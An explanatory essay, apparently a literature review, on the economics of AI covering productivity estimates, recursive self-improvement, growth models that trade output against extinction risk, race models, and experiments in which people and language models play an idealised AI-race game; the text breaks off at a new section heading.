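Because the inputs are uncertain, the economist Nick Bloom and his co-authors asked executives what they expected. About 70 percent of firms already used AI, according to a Princeton summary of their work (2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three. That productivity gain is roughly twice Acemoglu's in a third of the time, and because it exceeds the gain in output, it implies slightly fewer workers. Even these gains are far below the double-digit growth that some AI developers predict.

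American productivity has risen faster since late 2022 than before the pandemic, and economists disagree about AI's role in this. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas changed his mind in March 2026 after seeing the first signs of gains from AI in official data that had been revised upward. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford drew a similar conclusion from a quarter in which GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent while revisions removed about 403,000 jobs from the official count. But The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that data-centre spending could explain the same growth.

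Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a small set of industries accounts for most of the pickup in U.S. productivity growth. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but AI adoption explains little of the overall change. Their evidence is consistent with AI still spreading and doesn't rule out larger gains later.

### When one task holds up the rest

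The task formula works well for small improvements but can mislead for very large ones. Suppose a worker makes a product in two half-hour steps, so output is one unit an hour. AI then speeds up the first step.

| First step takes | Second step takes | Units per hour | First step's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.82 | 9% |
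| 18 seconds | 30 minutes | 1.98 | 1% |
| No time | 30 minutes | 2.00 | 0% |

Making the first step ten times faster raises output by 82 percent, but making it ten times faster again adds only 9 percent. Even if the first step takes no time, output can't exceed two units an hour, because every product still needs the second step. Economists call tasks like these complements, and the slow one a bottleneck or weak link. If either step alone could produce the good, an instant first step would remove the limit.

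Acemoglu gives the example of dictation software, which he has used for his writing since 1997. A recent version is advertised as 99 percent accurate, but the remaining errors can change the meaning of a sentence, so he still has to reread every email.

The same thing can happen between industries. The working paper *Miracle or Myth* finds that uneven gains from AI can reduce the total gain, according to the blog himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*. Industries that improve slowly come to make up more of the economy, especially if consumers won't switch to products that have become cheaper. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

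A bottleneck limits the total gain from automation, but that gain can still be large. If AI does 95 percent of the work at no cost and people still do the other 5 percent, output can rise twentyfold. That is about 6 percent growth a year if the rise takes 50 years, and about 35 percent a year if it takes ten. Economists who agree on the total gain can therefore disagree widely about the growth rate.

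### Growth when machines can do everything

In a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines gradually take over tasks that complement one another. As long as some tasks need people, those tasks limit growth, however good the machines become at the rest.

Full automation removes that limit. In an ordinary economy, extra machines become less useful because there are too few workers to run them. Suppose machines can do everything, and a stock of machines worth 100 produces output worth 30 a year. If 10 of that replaces worn-out machines and 10 is consumed, the remaining 10 adds to the stock, and the economy grows by 10 percent a year without extra people. If machines also make each other more productive, the growth rate rises.

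In the scenarios Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024, the path of wages depends mainly on whether machines eventually automate every task. They rank tasks by how much computation each one needs, and growing computing power automates the least demanding tasks first. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually do them all, and wages rise at first and then collapse. If enough harder work always remains for people, wages can keep rising.

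*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, quantifies possible paths for the US economy to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The median answers in the paper's survey of American adults matched a middle scenario in which GDP is 8 percent higher by 2030. The scenarios show what follows from a given pace of AI progress but don't establish which pace is likely.

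Some economists accept that AI is progressing rapidly but don't expect extreme economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4 to 5 percent. Similarly, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

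### AI that speeds up AI research

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out AI's effect on research, which may be its most important effect. If AI helps to discover new technologies, it can raise the growth rate instead of giving a one-off gain, and this effect would be strongest if AI improved AI itself.

Cunningham and his co-authors ask when such a process would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. In their model, more research makes algorithms more efficient, so reaching a given capability takes less computation. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research. The strength of each of these three links is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. The loop sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is above 1.

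For the first link, they use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This means that doubling research effort doubles efficiency in the long run. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

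Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point, compounded. They base this on the period between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, when Anthropic's best model improved by 16 points and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. At that rate, a 4.5-point improvement raises research effort by about 48 percent instead of 100 percent. Each round of feedback is weaker than the last, as in the stable version of Richardson's arms race.

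That conclusion is fragile. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One estimate they cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, that lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. But they consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. If engineers had become only twice as productive, the top of the range in another survey they cite, the gain would be about 4 percent per point. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold.

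Research has weak links too. Suppose the computation needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. The table for the two-step product then applies unchanged, and progress comes as a spurt that fades unless AI also learns to improve the other process. The spurt might also be narrow, with AI improving quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while most of the economy changes little.

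Progress can be fast even with a weak loop, because the outside inputs are growing fast. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Developers also learn from one another. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that spread between organisations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is. Open publication, which removed the labs' reason to race in Gan's calibration, could therefore also speed up all the labs.

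### How large a prize these estimates imply

The growth forecasts imply very different advantages from getting AI first. Suppose one of two otherwise identical countries gets AI's benefits two years before the other. If AI adds 1.5 percent to GDP over ten years in equal steps, the leader is about 0.3 percent richer. If both economies grow by 15 percent a year, the leader is 32 percent richer.

If racing while its rival holds back raises a country's chance of coming first by 30 percentage points, as in the RAND example, it is worth about 0.1 percent of annual GDP in the first case and about 10 percent in the second, for as long as the lead lasts. Mutual restraint is stable if the expected loss from racing exceeds this gain, so under Acemoglu's forecast even a small perceived danger should be enough to keep two countries that care only about income from racing. Slow adoption further weakens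 the motive to race. If firms take decades to reorganise around AI, a country that develops it two years late has plenty of time to catch up, unless the leader learns something from early use that the follower can't copy, as Sytsma assumes.

This argument applies less well to companies. A productivity estimate measures what the whole economy gains, but a company can also gain by taking customers from competitors, as in the fixed-prize example for Fudenberg and Koh's model. Companies also act on the profits they expect, and many people who run AI companies expect far larger gains from AI than Acemoglu does.

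A government that accepted every number in Acemoglu's paper could still want to race for security reasons. GDP counts what people buy and sell, so a system that finds weaknesses in a rival's computer networks could change the balance of power while adding almost nothing to output. The narrow acceleration that Cunningham and his co-authors describe would be strongest in programming, where such a military advantage might arise. They warn separately that developers or governments with a small technical lead could gain a large lead in power if progress accelerates.

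### Leaving out the danger

None of these calculations includes a hazard rate or a payoff for being stronger than a rival. Cunningham and his co-authors discuss both, and note that sudden progress would leave less time to put safeguards in place, but their equations include neither. The omission is easy to defend for a ten-year productivity estimate like Acemoglu's. He set out to check claims about AI's effect on output, and a forecast of what happens if there is no disaster can be correct whatever the chance of disaster.

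Acemoglu does not treat a small economic effect as proof that AI is safe. He told Lichtenberg that the world needs global governance of AI and that the "AI race" must not get out of control. In an online debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he argues that laboratories may be building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence, and that the dangers to watch for depend on which it is. He bases his low estimate of the economic effect on the assumption that AI will remain poor at complex work for years. If so, an AI takeover is also less likely in that period, although a system could be dangerous long before most firms find it profitable.

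Leaving out the risk of catastrophe is harder to justify in scenarios with very fast growth. Acemoglu himself says that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to AGI, which is also the focus of most worries about extinction from AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly predicts that AI able to build its own successors would bring large benefits and possibly a greater risk of losing control. A forecast of 15 percent growth a year therefore describes only the outcomes in which catastrophe does not happen, and a government deciding whether to race for such growth would also need to know how likely those outcomes are.

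## Growth models that weigh output against extinction

The speaker in a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) said economists had largely neglected the risk that the whole system ends. Economists have used a small group of growth models that include this risk to study how much of it to accept in exchange for faster growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) develops a framework for weighing AI's benefits against the risk of existential catastrophe. Most of the models below have a single decision-maker, who can stop using AI whenever the danger outweighs the gain.

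### When to switch AI off

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers a society with an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the simplest model in the 2023 working paper by Jones, each year of use raises consumption at a rate *g* and carries a risk of extinction *δ*. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance of having survived is e^(−*δT*). A year of life with consumption *c* has utility *u*(*c*), and death has utility zero. Society chooses *T* to maximise

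e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*)

In this simplified model, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume *c* forever. Population and the discount rate scale the gains and losses equally, so neither affects the choice.

Another year of AI adds about *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to utility, where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of a little extra consumption. It also brings a chance *δ* of losing *u*(*c*). Society should stop when the two are equal:

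*g* = *δ* × *v*(*c*), where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so *v* is about 6.

With 10 percent yearly growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, society should run AI until *v* reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility, *v* = 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. *v* reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

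Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than logarithmic utility implies. They measure the rate with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. At a coefficient of 2, *u* = 7 − 1/*c* and *v* = 7*c* − 1, so *v* reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent. That growth takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction.

The table applies the same rule to other cases. Each cell gives the years of AI use and the resulting chance of extinction.

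| Risk aversion | Yearly risk of 0.5% | Yearly risk of 1% | Yearly risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 140 years, 50% | 40 years, 33% | None |
| 1.5 | 20 years, 10% | 8.1 years, 8% | None |
| 2 | 11 years, 5% | 4.5 years, 4% | None |
| 3 | 5.7 years, 3% | 2.4 years, 2% | None |

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, society never starts using AI, because 2 percent times 6 is 12 percent, which is more than the 10 percent growth rate. Jones says he made up the risk figures, so the table shows how the choice depends on them and is not a forecast. Safer AI can raise the total risk, because society uses it for longer.

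### Why the curvature of utility matters

Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite consumption would therefore raise utility by only a sixth, and a society whose consumption would otherwise stay constant should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it.

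Jones's second model compares a one-time extinction risk with an economy that would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. Because ordinary growth would provide half of the possible gain anyway, the highest acceptable risk falls from 14 to 7 percent. That limit rises to 93 percent with nearly logarithmic utility, and with exactly logarithmic utility any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses coefficients of relative risk aversion above 1, the value for logarithmic utility.

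Poorer societies should accept more risk under the same rule. At a coefficient of 2, a country with half of American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. It would start using AI at any yearly risk below 4 percent, whereas the limit for the United States is 1.7 percent. Two governments that agree on the risk could therefore disagree about whether to use AI.

### If AI lengthens lives

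An AI that can speed up growth might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that it cuts the annual death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
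| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a coefficient of 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than infinite consumption. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year plus the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent. That makes the future worth a third more, enough to justify a 25 percent risk of extinction even without extra consumption. Jones (2025) summarizes the reasoning in slides from November 2025: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I."

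Dying of cancer may be as bad for one person as dying in an extinction, but cancer doesn't end humanity. The planner in Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people reject this equivalence, and that rejecting it could lower the acceptable risk.

### Future people and the discount rate

In Jones's model, giving the future more weight favours caution if AI leaves death rates unchanged. With infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, lowering the discount rate, before mortality is added, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. The rate can be negative because Jones subtracts the birth rate from it. As the total discount rate approaches zero, the acceptable risk does too, because society is risking an almost unlimited future for a limited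 gain.

If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The total discount rate is then 0.05 percent with AI and 0.55 percent without it, so the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much.

This result depends on adding up the welfare of extra people. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and a utilitarian planner would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve this. A planner who cared mainly about whether humanity survives would accept much less. The two planners disagree about what makes a future good, which more data on AI can't settle.

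### How much to spend on making AI safer

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) takes the development of AI as given. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a death risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

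In the baseline case of Jones's March 2025 draft, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Counting only people alive today, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with different inputs, optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs.

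These percentages look too high on the draft's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent for ten years gives up about 1.6 years of consumption. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption, since Jones values the life remaining after ten years at about 120 years of consumption. The formula seems to count ten years of lost consumption as one year.

With all ten years counted, a purely selfish generation would spend nothing in the baseline case, where the risk is 1 percent. It would start spending at a risk of about 2.4 percent, and at 5 percent it would spend about 8 percent of GDP a year. Large spending could still be justified, because the median risk in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. In the baseline case, though, spending is justified only by concern for future people. Counting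 one future generation of the same size would justify about 5 percent of GDP a year, compared with 29.5 percent in the draft. The abstract of the published chapter still says that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most scenarios without any concern for future generations.

### When faster growth might be safer

Stopping is perfectly safe in Jones's 2024 model, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that it isn't safe if existing technology is dangerous. A society facing a 1 percent yearly hazard for ten years has a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. If it gets through the same stages of technology in five years, the chance falls to 4.9 percent. Speed helps only if a safer period follows, because a hazard that never falls towards zero eventually makes catastrophe certain.

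Wealth could bring about that safer period. In their model, a planner gives up some consumption to reduce the hazard, and the sacrifice matters less as people get richer. The hazard rises with technology and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as countries develop. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1.

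In a simulation with a coefficient of 1.5, the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, rises for about 25 years and then falls. The chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent, and leaping ten years ahead in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. Freezing technology at today's level would keep the hazard at 0.1 percent a year forever, so the chance of catastrophe would reach 35 percent after about 430 years and keep rising.

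The discount rate in this model may include natural extinction risks that nobody can prevent, so a positive rate need not mean that future people matter less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect growth to improve safety because greater wealth makes the planner more careful. Valuing the future more, which lowers the discount rate, has the same effect.

Their argument for speed assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together, or that policy adapts. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on their own timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, which turns a possible catastrophe into a certain one. An AI race seems closer to that case, since it speeds up one risky technology without necessarily speeding up the laws and safety research needed to control it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds value in directing scientific effort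 towards goals other than acceleration, especially if transformative AI could arrive soon.

The argument also weakens if the danger comes from taking each new step, as part of it does in Gan's calibration. If each step carries a fixed risk, taking the steps sooner doesn't change the total risk. If the hazard rises with the square of the speed, moving twice as fast halves the time but quadruples the hazard, so the total risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

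### Waiting to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast to adopt a technology while society is still learning about its harms. According to Jones's summary, delaying adoption can be best if the harms are partly irreversible.

An invented example shows why irreversible harm can justify waiting to adopt AI. In the example, AI has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is harmless, its benefits are worth 100 if society adopts it now, or 95 if society first waits a year to find out. If adopting harmful AI causes a loss of 200 that can't be undone, adopting now is worth 80 − 40 = 40 on average. Waiting is worth 76, because society then adopts AI only if it is harmless. If society can reverse the harm at a cost of 10, adopting now is worth 78 on average, more than waiting. Waiting also has no benefit if society can learn about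 the harm only by using AI.

Gan also considers how long a pause should last, comparing the benefit of another month of safety research with the risk of another month of exposure to existing systems. His other calibrated models use the same condition, which he traces to Binder (2021) and Bostrom (2026). Suppose launching a new system carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, each month of research cuts the remaining risk by a twentieth, and existing systems carry a 0.3 percent risk a month. Waiting improves the chance of survival until the launch risk falls to about 5.7 percent, which takes about two years.

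In Bostrom's multiphase model, a later pause can be worth more than an early one. Gan likewise allows safety research to become more productive as AI advances, but notes that a late pause can't reduce dangers that have already passed. Such results can be sensitive to coding errors. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that extends Jones's model to pauses, an August 2025 correction to the code revealed cases in which it was best to pause.

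Gan also estimates what waiting would cost customers, in a calculation that represents a rival only as a deadline. In his calibrated scenario, a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along its original path. Because computing power quadruples each year, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research, instead of half, to progress at the original pace. The cheapest plan that meets his limits on risk and delay begins with 7.5 months of safety research and costs customers 4.1 percent of the value of five years' AI services. If safety research is only just productive enough to guarantee both limits, the cost rises to 13 percent and an 8 percent chance of catastrophe remains, compared with 75 percent in the calibrated full-speed case.

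### Two countries in a one-country model

All these results assume that society can make a collective decision about AI, which *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, another forum post, calls "a big if". A country that stops developing AI on its own may still face the danger from a rival that continues.

Jones's rule can be applied to two countries that share a risk of extinction. Each year of using AI gives a country 10 percent growth and adds 1 percent to the shared risk. Each country considers only its own possible loss, so it stops using AI when its *v* reaches 10, as a country without a rival would. With logarithmic utility, both use AI for 40 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55 percent. Each country's expected utility is 4.5, compared with 6 if neither used AI.

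A planner who counted the harm to both countries would have neither begin using AI, because the harm from each country's AI is 2 percent of *v* a year, or 12 percent at the start, which is more than the 10 percent growth. At a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the countries use AI for only 4.5 years each, but their expected utility still falls from 6 to 5.8. The shared hazard is enough to produce this outcome, even without a prize for coming first.

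As in the coordination game at the start, a country whose rival already uses AI will use it too if doing so adds nothing to the risk of extinction. If doing so would add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk, the loss would be 12 percent, so the country stays out.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026) adds a prize for winning to Jones's model. The paper is an unreviewed student draft, so its numbers are only illustrative. Two teams compete as in Armstrong's race, but they do it by using more AI instead of cutting safety. The loser gets 30 percent less consumption than the winner, a gap based loosely on Japan, whose GDP per person in 1980 was about 77 percent of America's.

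In the main example, the follower needs 1.8 more units of AI use than the leader to overtake it, which adds about 1.8 percentage points of risk. A unit corresponds to a year of AI in Jones's model. The leader has to use so much AI that both teams are rich enough for the follower to prefer losing to taking that extra risk. In the draft, this requires 139 units instead of the planner's 40, and the chance of survival falls from 67 to 25 percent. (The draft prints these probabilities as 0.67% and 0.25%.)

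Currie's equation leaves out the growth the follower would gain from the extra 1.8 units. Including that growth raises the leader's AI use to about 239 units and lowers the chance of survival to about 9 percent.

The draft also suggests that faster growth could ease a race, because richer rivals have less reason to risk their lives for more consumption. This holds only if losing is tolerable. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can make a country spend on dangerous technology however rich it is. Currie's model produces a similar result when the loser keeps only a tenth of the winner's consumption. With the missing growth included, the follower gives up only after about 1,330 units of AI use, when the chance of survival is about two in a million.

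## Experiments on how people and AI systems play a race

Most of the models so far assume that players work out their best choice. Two studies from the summer of 2026 instead had people, and then language models, play a small race game and recorded their choices. The game comes from evolutionary models, in which developers copy whoever is doing well.

### A race among imitators

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds. In each round, a team plays either safe, which costs it 1, or unsafe, which costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. Two teams divide a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish the race also wins a large prize. Playing unsafe risks a setback that wipes out all of a team's earnings, and a team that plays unsafe half the time runs half the risk of one that always does.

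In a short race, the prize is nearly all that matters. Two teams that play the same way each get half of it, but two unsafe teams finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round. Unsafe play is therefore better for both teams if the risk of a setback is below 33 percent. It also spreads by imitation at much higher risks, because an unsafe team always beats a safe one. Against an even mix of rivals, safe play does better only if the risk is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, imitation leaves all the teams worse off. With five teams, the upper limit rises to 94 percent.

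In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize. If nobody monitors the teams, two safe teams earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe teams earn 2 each before the risk is deducted. Two unsafe teams therefore earn more together than two safe ones when the risk is below 50 percent. But teams that start safe and then copy their rival's last move tend to displace unsafe teams once the risk is above 25 percent. When the risk is between 25 and 50 percent, teams therefore tend to play safe even though they would earn more together by playing unsafe, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking. Their measure of welfare counts only the teams' payoffs, not harm to anyone else.

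In an extension, a setback also wipes out a safe rival's earnings. This hardly changes short races, where a safe team that loses has earned little. In long races, the 25 percent threshold rises to 50 percent, because playing safe no longer protects a team from its rival's setback. The extension is much milder than a shared catastrophe, since a team can lose only what it has earned in the race. The risk is also the same whether one team or both are unsafe. If each unsafe team could independently ruin both, mutual safety would earn teams more in a long race at any risk above 29 percent, rather than 50 percent.

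In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) let each team race only against its neighbours in a network. Arranging the teams in a grid, with four neighbours each, changes almost nothing. Networks with a few highly connected hubs reduce unsafe play in short races, and forcing the hubs to play safe reduces it further. Hubs have this influence because they collect payoffs from many races at once and their neighbours copy high earners. Dividing each team's payoff by its number of neighbours removes most of the effect. The hub networks have about a thousand teams, so the results are only a rough guide to a race among a handful of AI companies.

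### What 340 people did

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. They played in pairs, with each person representing a company. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit per round if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

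The game lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only winning or tied players could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the player's share of unsafe choices.

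The table gives the average total payoff for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum setback risk is 10 percent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the payoffs in the table form a coordination game. But players can also switch between safe and unsafe play from round to round. Someone who plays unsafe in one of nine rounds beats an always-safe rival by half a step, and faces a setback risk of only 10 percent even when the maximum is 90 percent. Both players choosing safe in every round is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the groups.

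A player can also earn more by losing the race. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays unsafe. A player who starts safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind, never faces a setback and earns 16.6 on average, compared with 6.8 for playing unsafe from the start.

From the second round on, people played unsafe 64 percent of the time on average when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first two groups behaved. Its higher share of unsafe play is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in the main regressions, which account for nationality and for paired players' influence on each other. The groups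 also played at different times, and 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The evidence that people responded to the risk at all is therefore weak.

### Rivals, position and attitudes to risk

People tended to match their rival. The odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. The effect is smaller in Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout. For a player who has just played safe and is level with the rival, the odds ratio in that analysis is about 1.3 rather than 1.9 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent matching may therefore come from pairs in which both players favoured unsafe play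 anyway.

The claim in the paper's title has less support. Being behind is clearly associated with more unsafe play only after a round in which both players were safe. Even that result is significant only when the regression includes the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 without it). In a simpler regression that assumes position has the same effect after every kind of round, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe, perhaps because unsafe play was how they had got ahead.

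Before the race, each person showed their attitude to risk by picking one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. Both designers of the human experiment co-wrote the study. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The study calls these frontier models, but most are small, inexpensive versions.

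Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The share was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the Gemini models. The next table shows unsafe play by maximum risk for the five models with published figures. Its human figures leave out the first round, and its last row gives the evolutionary model's prediction at its main setting.

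| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither people nor these five models show the sharp drop that the evolutionary model predicts. Its predictions come close to the human results only when Fernández Domingos and Han make the simulated players behave much more randomly.

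Claude Opus 5 did switch sharply, playing unsafe almost every time at the 10 percent maximum and almost never at 90 percent. Its overall unsafe share of 33 percent implies that it nearly always played safe at 60 percent too. In the payoff table above, these choices give two identical players the highest joint payoff. But Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself, so this doesn't show how it would treat a rival that behaved differently.

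The models' play also varied less than people's. Pham and colleagues grouped similar games and found eleven common patterns, and human players showed all eleven. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games, and two patterns covered all of Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, since about half of its games fit no common pattern. Some of the difference between models and people is unsurprising, because sixty runs of one model are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people.

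The models' behaviour depended heavily on a sentence in the prompt that described their role. Describing the company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should check this before interpreting a model's choices, but their detailed check covers only Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race. The human players had to pass a comprehension test before they could start. Without a similar check on the seven main models, researchers cannot rule out that some of their choices were reactions to the words "safe" and "unsafe" rather than to the payoffs.

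Only the two nano models played in races with more than two players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These figures don't isolate the effect of extra rivals, because the payoffs changed too. When everyone plays safe, each player earns 1 per round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 per round in a five-player race.

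Position in the race affected how often GPT-5-nano played unsafe but hardly affected the other model. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. With a risk-seeking executive, it played unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

### Testing a shared catastrophe

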